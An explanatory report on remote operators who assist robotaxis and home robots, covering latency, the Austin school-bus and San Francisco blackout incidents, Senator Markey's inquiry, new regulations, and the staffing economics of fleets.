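The operator also sees only what the cameras transmit and can't feel the vehicle move. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) lists delay, limited awareness of the situation and insufficient feedback among the main problems of remote driving. Operators of humanoid robots have the same difficulty when they can't feel what the robot is touching.

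Operators also need time before they can assess the scene. They have to check and confirm the notification and connect to the vehicle, according to experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025). A remote driver also has to bring the vehicle back to a safe state before returning control to its software.

Long idle periods are a bigger problem for some operators than for others. Tesla's and Waymo's operators wait for requests, so they don't have to watch for problems while little is happening. Telexistence's operators in Manila monitor shop robots day and night, which is much closer to the work Bainbridge described.

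Operators on call can still get tired, and the companies handle this differently. Aurora's operators work 12-hour day or night shifts, Interiano wrote. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, on shifts of less than eight hours. Tesla uses software to detect inattention, and Waymo lets operators log out whenever they need a rest. None of the companies' letters includes figures on whether operators make more mistakes late in a shift.

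### Delay in steering and in advice

*Latency* is the time information takes to travel between the robot and the operator. It affects a remote driver twice, because the video is old when it arrives and the steering command then takes time to reach the car. Suppose the two delays add up to half a second. The table shows how far a car travels in that time, not counting the operator's reaction time.

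| Speed | Distance covered in half a second |
|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.4 m |
| 10 mph | 2.2 m |
| 30 mph | 6.7 m |
| 65 mph | 14.5 m |

If a child stepped into the road ahead of a remotely driven car travelling at 30 mph, the car would travel more than its own length before the operator's response took effect, even if the operator reacted instantly. Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving cuts that distance to two metres, which is still a lot in a crowded car park.

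When a remote operator advises a car, most of the delay is the time the person takes to respond. If a reply takes five seconds, including half a second of transmission, halving the transmission time shortens the wait by only 5%. A stopped car can usually wait five seconds, but a cyclist riding at 15 mph covers about 34 metres in that time, so advice that was safe when given may be unsafe when the car acts on it. The car therefore has to check the road again before acting, even with a fast connection.

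A collision in Santa Monica shows how software and remote operators can divide the work. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, a driverless Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student on foot, who had minor injuries. The software did the braking, where a delay of a few hundred milliseconds would have mattered a great deal. An operator in Novi, Michigan, then called the emergency services, which such a delay would hardly have affected, and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

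Even a stopped car cannot always wait minutes for help, especially if it is blocking an ambulance. Long waits are most likely when many cars need help at once. Suppose 50 operators are on duty and each request takes 20 seconds. If 500 cars ask for help at the same moment, the last one waits more than three minutes for its answer, even if no operator pauses between requests.

### What experiments have measured

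The best-known figure for remote driving comes from a 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. Its 28 participants already drove worse with a latency of about 300 milliseconds. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* cites earlier research in which people tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones, which are common on mobile networks. A connection's average latency can therefore understate how hard it is to steer over that connection.

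Remote drivers also need practice. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed remote driving on real streets in Las Vegas. Safety-related events were most frequent before drivers had 200 km of remote experience. For example, drivers braked late for traffic signs or reacted impatiently to other road users.

This is a problem for a company that uses remote driving only as a last resort. At 10 mph, Tesla's top speed for remote driving, an operator would need more than 12 hours to cover 200 km. If each rescue moved a car 50 metres, that would take 4,000 rescues. Tesla gives its operators classroom and behind-the-wheel training and has them practise on simulated cases, and moving a car slowly out of a junction is easier than driving across Las Vegas. But its operators will get little practice on live cars, and Bainbridge would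 have expected their skills to fade.

There is less experimental evidence on advice. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), 23 people tried different ways of guiding automated vehicles past road works. The researchers describe the results as a best-case baseline for remote operation, because the participants were rather young and faced only one scenario. They did not test latency. None of these experiments measured how often an operator gives a stopped car the wrong answer, which is the figure that matters most for a service like Waymo's.

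### Senator Markey's investigation

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to each of seven self-driving companies. He asked what remote operators may do, how often they step in, where they work, what licences they hold, how long signals take, how the companies prevent fatigue and hacking, and whether remote help had contributed to any crash or near miss. His office published its conclusions in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

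Markey and the companies both have an interest in how this evidence looks. Markey criticizes the industry, and his staff describe a "stunning lack of transparency". The companies chose what to disclose in their answers and withheld, among other things, how often operators intervene.

The companies gave these one-way latencies, some of them in later correspondence with Markey's staff.

| Company | Typical latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
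|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, operators abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to operator, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's staff acknowledge that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. They still argue that the spread in latency "exposes serious risks", and cite the 300-millisecond finding. But that finding is about steering, and six of the seven companies told Markey that their operators do not drive the vehicles remotely. Tesla's operators can, so its missing figure is more worrying than the other companies' numbers.

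Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with operators abroad, and about half of its operators work in the Philippines. McNamara wrote that distance matters much less than the route a signal takes through the network, and that Waymo's US centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's staff reply that latency overseas is two-thirds higher. Distance explains about half of the extra 100 milliseconds, because light in optical fibre needs roughly 55 milliseconds to cover the 11,000 km between San Francisco and Manila. But an extra tenth of a second each way makes little difference to a reply that takes several seconds.

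The argument about licences is stronger, because a person may need to know local rules to answer a question about a road sign or a school bus. Waymo's overseas operators hold Philippine driving licences, while the other companies require US ones, except for a few Motional agents who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability. McNamara wrote that Waymo trains its overseas operators in the road rules of the places they serve, retrains them every six months and leaves the most complex emergencies to staff in the US. An independent exam on those rules would test the operators' knowledge better than either kind of licence.

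Waymo's main answer to these concerns is that its software keeps control of the car and can reject unsafe advice. The other companies made similar promises. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the operator had been looking at an old picture.

McNamara also cited a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that the centre's practices matched the industry's own guidance. Such an audit can show that operators receive proper training, but not how often they give wrong answers. Waymo tracks whether its operators' answers are correct, and publishing their error rate would be more informative.

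### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for it. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), states that the Waymo then passed the bus while it was still loading students.

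1. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo sent its operators a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane next to the Waymo.
4. An operator in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody crashed. The car's software had done the difficult part by stopping and requesting help, and then the person got the answer wrong.

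The NTSB has not yet said why the operator answered "No". Markey's staff wondered whether the operator lacked a US licence or was looking at outdated video, but neither explanation fits well. The operator was in Michigan, not the Philippines, so probably had a US licence. The stop arms were out from when the car stopped until after it drove off, so video half a second old would still have shown them out.

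The case also shows the limits of the promise that a car will refuse unsafe advice. A car can check a suggested path with its sensors, but here the operator supplied a fact that the software had requested because its own assessment was uncertain. The lane ahead appeared clear, so the car had no obvious basis for rejecting the answer.

Waymo could make this kind of mistake less likely by requiring a second operator to agree before the car drives past anything that might be a school bus. Only a "no" would need this check, because a wrong "yes" makes the car wait for perhaps half a minute, while a wrong "no" may endanger a child. If each operator were wrong once in 100 times and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. The real improvement would be smaller because both would be looking at the same video.

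Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so an operator who makes the same mistake may be no worse than the people on the street. But Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry in October 2025 because of an Atlanta case it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. In December Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The Austin incident, a month later, shows that an operator can still undo the benefit of improved software.

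Waymo's letter to Markey, dated five weeks after the incident, does not mention it. McNamara treated the answer to the question about crashes and near misses involving remote help as confidential business information. Waymo may not have counted the incident as a near miss, but the public learned of the operator's role only because federal investigators published it.

The investigation continues, and the NTSB is also looking into another Waymo that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

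### Rules for remote staff

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted some of the most detailed rules. They distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants, much as SAE International's standard does. The department first proposed requiring a permit for both, but the final version requires one only for remote drivers, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

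Remote assistants need training and a valid driving licence. According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the department has confirmed that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo can keep using operators in the Philippines. Remote assistants and remote drivers must both be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop, immobilise it and follow instructions from the emergency services. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of cars have no such limit.

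During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. Rules in force since 1 July 2026 address this problem by requiring companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know what is happening around the car. Officials can also declare an emergency zone, which gives companies two minutes to order their cars out, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

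Answering the phone quickly doesn't guarantee that the car will move. A new rule requires companies to report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. They must say how long the car stood there and what they tried first. These reports should show when advice was not enough to free a car, but they would not include a case like the one in Austin, because that car drove on. If a company breaks the rules, the department can now limit its fleet, its hours or the roads it uses, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November.

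Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. Companies there will need a licence and a plan for responding to emergencies, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

Germany has regulated remote assistance since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires a "technical supervisor" for each driverless vehicle, a person who can approve manoeuvres from a distance and switch off the vehicle's driving system. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and make a safe stop instead if the manoeuvre would endanger people. This is the same protection that the US companies promise, and it could likewise fail if a supervisor gave a car a wrong fact. A separate regulation has allowed remote driving since December 2025, as a five-year trial.

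Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that runs vehicles with no responsible person inside will need a licence and must detect and deal with problems during each journey. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot services before then. Separately, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended in 2023 that Britain prohibit remote driving from abroad because the police could not easily enforce the law against a driver in another country.

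### Operators who see into homes

Car companies can more easily limit what their operators see than home robot companies can. Motional's operators have no access to the cameras or microphones inside the car, and May Mobility does not keep the raw data it streams to operators once a session ends. An operator who guides a robot through someone's laundry has to see the room, and a company that wants to train its software on the session has to keep the recording, which increases the number of people who might see it. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that contract workers who labelled images for training had shared online pictures taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot said that the people in those homes had agreed to the recording, but they are unlikely to have expected workers to share the pictures online. Face blurring and no-go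 zones, which 1X offers, reduce the harm from a leak. Owners would be better protected if the company also deleted recordings by default and asked permission before using any of them for training.

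## Whether the costs fall as fleets grow

A company that wants its robots to get answers within seconds has to pay some operators to sit and wait. The cost per robot depends on how often robots ask for help, how long each answer takes and how much of the operators' time is idle. A larger fleet reduces the share of time that operators are idle, but only up to a point.

### How many operators a fleet needs

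On average, the number of operators busy at any moment is

busy operators = robots × requests per robot-hour × hours per request.

Suppose 1,000 robots each send one request an hour, and an operator takes a minute to handle each one. Then about 17 operators are busy on average (1,000 × 1/60). False alarms count as requests, because an operator has to look at them too.

Seventeen operators on duty would not be enough, because requests arrive at irregular intervals. The Danish engineer Agner Erlang worked out the mathematics for telephone exchanges more than a century ago. His formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that most are short, while a few take much longer. With 17 operators, nine requests in ten would wait, and the average wait would be almost three minutes. With 22, about 15% would wait, and the average wait would be 11 seconds.

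Larger fleets need proportionally fewer spare operators, because random peaks and lulls in robots' requests for help partly cancel out. If 17 operators are busy on average, the number needed typically varies by about four in either direction. If 167 are busy on average, it varies by about 13, which is a much smaller share. The table shows how many operators a company needs if it wants no more than one request in six to wait.

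| Robots | Operators busy on average | Operators on duty | Robots per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 22 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 167 | 183 | 55 |

Growing from 100 robots to 1,000 cuts the operator cost per robot by 45%, but growing from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts it by only another 17%. No fleet in this example could exceed 60 robots per operator, because each robot takes up one minute of an operator's time every hour.

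After that, the cost falls only if robots request help less often or operators answer faster. If the 1,000 robots made half as many requests, the company would need 13 operators instead of 22. But software tends to eliminate the easy requests first, as Motional found with stationary obstacles. If the remaining requests took twice as long to answer, the company would save nothing.

A round-the-clock service also has to employ several times as many operators as it has on duty. Staffing one position at all hours takes 4.2 full-time workers, so keeping 22 operators on duty takes about 92 employees, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

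### When requests arrive together

Erlang's formula fails when one event makes many robots ask for help at once. If the 1,000 robots suddenly send five times as many requests, 5,000 arrive each hour, but 22 operators can answer only 1,320.

If each robot stops until it gets an answer, about 400 would be stuck after ten minutes. The queue would level off at around 740, because a waiting robot sends no new requests. Each robot would then wait more than half an hour for every 12 minutes it worked. To keep waits short during such a surge, the company would need about 95 operators, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

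A larger fleet does not solve this problem. In the table, the company with 10,000 robots has ten times as many as the company with 1,000, but its operators can absorb only about three times as many extra requests (980 an hour compared with 320). If a power cut makes just 1,000 of its robots request help five times as often, it adds 4,000 requests an hour, about four times what the operators can absorb. The company saved money by keeping less spare operator capacity per robot, but that makes such a surge harder to handle.

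### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At the peak, about 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were dark by noon, but for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m., the company began returning cars to its depot because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars to confirm that a signal was dark rose well above their usual level, and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and started parking its cars or calling them back.

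Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. That is an average of about two stops per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. Waymo also says the total includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often a car was waiting for an operator.

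More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, and the city's emergency workers moved two of them. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

A shortage of operators may not be the whole explanation. If a third of the day's roughly 7,000 crossings at dark signals fell in the busiest hour, every crossing produced a request, and each answer took 30 seconds, about 19 operators could have handled them. Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. It may have had far fewer in December, or many operators may have been busy with cars stuck in traffic, which probably took longer to help.

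In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that a poor system for sorting requests and assigning them to operators might also explain the delays. He has seen companies with such systems, and thinks they can cause longer delays than a lack of staff would by itself. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An operator who answers requests in order of arrival might spend a minute on a car that cannot move until the one in front does. Koopman likewise called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

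Waymo's main remedy is to send its cars information about regional outages, which reduces the number of requests. The company also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. These measures are much cheaper than keeping dozens of extra operators on duty, but they only help with blackouts. An earthquake might instead cause a surge of requests about blocked roads.

A more general remedy is to reduce the number of robots that might need help. Zoox wrote in its letter to Senator Markey that it tracks how busy its operators are and, if necessary, will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more operators or move requests to another centre. A company loses fares when it withdraws cars, but those cars cannot block an ambulance. It has to withdraw them before requests pile up, however, and Waymo did not suspend its service until almost an hour after requests surged.

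Fleets can also stall for other reasons. On 31 March 2026, nearly 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Caixin Global's *Chinese robotaxi firms race to cut costs* (2026) called it a major operational failure. If a fault in shared software or a network stops the cars, even a large team of operators may not be able to restart them.

Some of the cost of a stalled fleet falls on people outside the company. Smith argues that emergency workers in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising driverless cars. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives agreed that the city's emergency workers should not have to move the company's cars. A company that paid each time emergency workers moved one of its cars would have a stronger reason to prepare for surges.

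### What Waymo's staffing implies

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 operators on duty at any time for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per operator. The number of cars in service per operator must be lower, because some cars are always charging or under repair.

The cars drove about four million miles a week. Together they covered almost 24,000 miles every hour, or 340 miles for each hour that an operator was on duty. If they averaged 15 mph while moving, about 1,600 cars were moving at a typical moment, or 23 per operator.

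At that scale, remote help is cheap. Waymo provided about 400,000 paid trips a week, or 34 for each hour of operator work. If an operator costs $20 an hour, remote help adds about 59 cents to each trip. A taxi driver who earned the same and completed two trips an hour would add $10 per trip.

Human Progress's *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* argues that so few people could cover so many cars only if the software handled the vast majority of situations by itself. Seventy people could not steer 1,600 cars, so the software must do most of the driving, but the staffing ratio doesn't show how often the cars ask for help. If a request takes 30 seconds and operators are busy three quarters of the time, 70 operators can answer 6,300 requests an hour, enough for Waymo's cars to ask for help about every four miles. If operators are busy only a quarter of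 the time, the cars would be asking about every 11 miles.

The 70 operators are also only a small part of the workforce. McNamara lists mechanics, electricians, security guards, depot managers and people who prepare cars for passengers. Other teams talk to passengers and manage emergencies, and roadside staff recover stranded cars. Halving the number of remote operators would not halve these other costs.

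Waymo has grown since February, reaching 3,500 cars and more than 500,000 paid trips a week by June, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). The November recall covered 4,488 cars, and a fleet that size would need about 105 operators on duty at February's ratio. If Waymo published the current number of operators on duty, outsiders could see whether its need for them is growing more slowly than its fleet.

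### Cruise and other fleets

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, disclosed more about its remote help than most companies do now, though mainly in response to press reports. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles and that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2023).

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that the figure of four to five miles measured how often cars started a request. Many requests resolved themselves before a person looked, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. Gizmodo quoted him as saying the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reported that the company had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

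These figures are consistent with each other. An assistant covering 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time would be busy 30% of the time, and one covering 20 cars at 4% would be busy 80% of the time. The assistants were also a small part of the workforce. If each post takes 4.2 people to staff, having one assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 cars means 0.21 to 0.28 assistants employed per car, less than a fifth of the 1.5 employees per car.

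DSHR's Blog estimated that staff and equipment cost $306 a day for each Cruise car, $162 more than a human driver at $18 an hour. That comparison appears to assume one eight-hour shift. A car that worked two shifts a day would replace two drivers, who would cost $288, nearly closing the gap. If Waymo had needed as many workers per car as Cruise, it would have employed about 4,500 people for its 3,000 cars, compared with the roughly 300 remote operators it had.

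The table compares published figures for several kinds of robot, again assuming that an operator costs $20 an hour.

| Fleet | Robots per operator | Operator cost per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese robotaxis under earlier rules | About 3 | $6.67 |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15–20 | $1.00–$1.33 |
| Pony.ai, early 2025 | 20 | $1.00 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | At most 43 | At least $0.47 |
| Telexistence's drinks robots | Up to 50 | At least $0.40 |
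| Plus One's warehouse arms | Perhaps 50–100 | $0.20–$0.40 |
| Cognicept's hotel robots, 2019 estimate | 300–500 | $0.04–$0.07 |

The Plus One figure is a rough calculation based on the 15 to 30 minutes of help that each of the company's arms seems to need per day. It assumes that the arms run 24 hours a day and that operators are never idle, so the real number is probably lower. The Waymo figure counts the whole fleet, so Waymo's lead over Cruise may be smaller than it looks. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, aimed to reach 30 cars per operator by the end of 2025, according to Human Progress.

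For delivery robots, Sacra's *Robots per Operator Drive Delivery Profitability* calls the number of robots that one operator can safely cover the key operating measure, but gives no figure for any company. In a made-up example where an operator costs $20 an hour and each robot makes two deliveries an hour, the operator adds $10 to each delivery when covering one robot, $1 when covering ten, and 20 cents when covering 50, so most of the saving comes from the first ten robots.

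Once a fleet passes that stage, other costs matter more. Pony.ai earns a profit on each car in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. But Lee reports in *Robotaxi revenue surges fivefold* that the company's net loss is still widening, and that research and depreciation are hurting its results. Caixin Global puts the company's break-even point at 40,000 to 50,000 vehicles. Pony.ai had 1,446 in late March. A larger fleet would help mainly by spreading software development costs over more cars. At 30 cars per operator, a fleet of 45,000 would still need 1,500 operators on duty if all the cars were in service.

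### Request rates that companies keep secret

The most useful number for all these calculations is how often robots request help, but Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their operators step in.

The companies gave different reasons. McNamara argued that the figures would show competitors how Waymo's engineering is progressing, but he said requests per mile had fallen materially and that Waymo expected further large improvements. May Mobility said its rate was constantly changing and that the figures could mislead because companies do not measure them in a standard way. Aurora said only that the frequency varies.

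May Mobility has a point, since a cautious car may send many requests that it then resolves by itself. Companies could avoid this problem by publishing how many minutes operators spend on requests per 1,000 miles. Waymo's operators were on duty for about 176 minutes per 1,000 miles in February, so they spent at most that long on requests, and possibly only a small fraction of it.

The secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether a company is ready for a surge. At a state hearing on 9 January, Waymo's representative Jack Stoddard would not say how many cars had stalled in the blackout, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo published the number of stops three weeks later, with no obvious harm to its business. At the city's hearing in March, it refused to give the ratio of operators to cars, although two weeks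 earlier it had published its fleet size and the number of operators on duty. It also declined to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

### The cost of help at home

Home robots are the hardest case, because an operator may have to do a whole chore. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that the NEO robot rents for $499 a month with a six-month commitment. If an operator costs $20 an hour, the rent pays for about 25 hours of operator time a month, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot, repairs, delivery or software.

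Building the robot could use up much of the rent. If NEO costs 1X $12,000 to build and lasts four years, that is $250 a month, which leaves enough for about 12 hours of operator time a month, or 25 minutes a day. A customer who stops after six months will have paid $2,994, so 1X would have to rent the robot out several more times to recover the cost of building it.

Under these assumptions, the business works only if the robot does most of the work by itself. If NEO does chores for two hours a day, or 60 hours a month, an operator could be in control for about a fifth of that time before 1X started to lose money. The operator would cost $120 a month if in control for 10% of the time, and $1,200 if in control for all of it.

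Lower wages would help. At $5 an hour, the full rent would pay for 100 hours of operator time a month, or more than three hours a day, although 1X would still have to pay for the robot. Pooling operators may help less than it does for robotaxis, because many households will want their chores done at similar times and an operator folding one family's laundry cannot switch to another robot after ten seconds.

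Selling NEO outright for $20,000 creates a different problem, because 1X gets the money once but the robot may need help for years. An owner who used one operator-hour a day would cost the company about $7,300 a year, unless it charged extra for help. 1X could count some of this as spending on training data, but data from the thousandth load of laundry is probably worth less than data from the first.

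The rental service has not yet had a real test. 1X's *NEO Home Robot* page says that rented robots will ship later than the first ones it sells.

### Whether cheap help slows automation

If operators are cheap enough, a company may have little reason to replace them. Vogt wrote in 2023 that because Cruise's cars needed help only 2% to 4% of the time, "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further". He also thought it was useful for people to review some situations.

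At $20 an hour, keeping 70 operators on duty around the clock would cost Waymo about $12 million a year. Halving their number would save about $6 million a year, which might pay for a small team of engineers. If every operator cost $5 an hour, the saving would be only $1.5 million. About half of Waymo's operators work in the Philippines, where low wages could weaken the financial incentive to reduce requests for help.

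The incentive to reduce requests returns as fleets grow, because one software improvement reduces requests from every car. With ten times as many cars and the same request rate, halving the number of operators would save about $60 million a year at wages of $20 an hour, or $15 million at $5. Companies would have reason to reduce requests even if operators cost very little. During the San Francisco power outage, cars that didn't need an operator's confirmation could keep moving.
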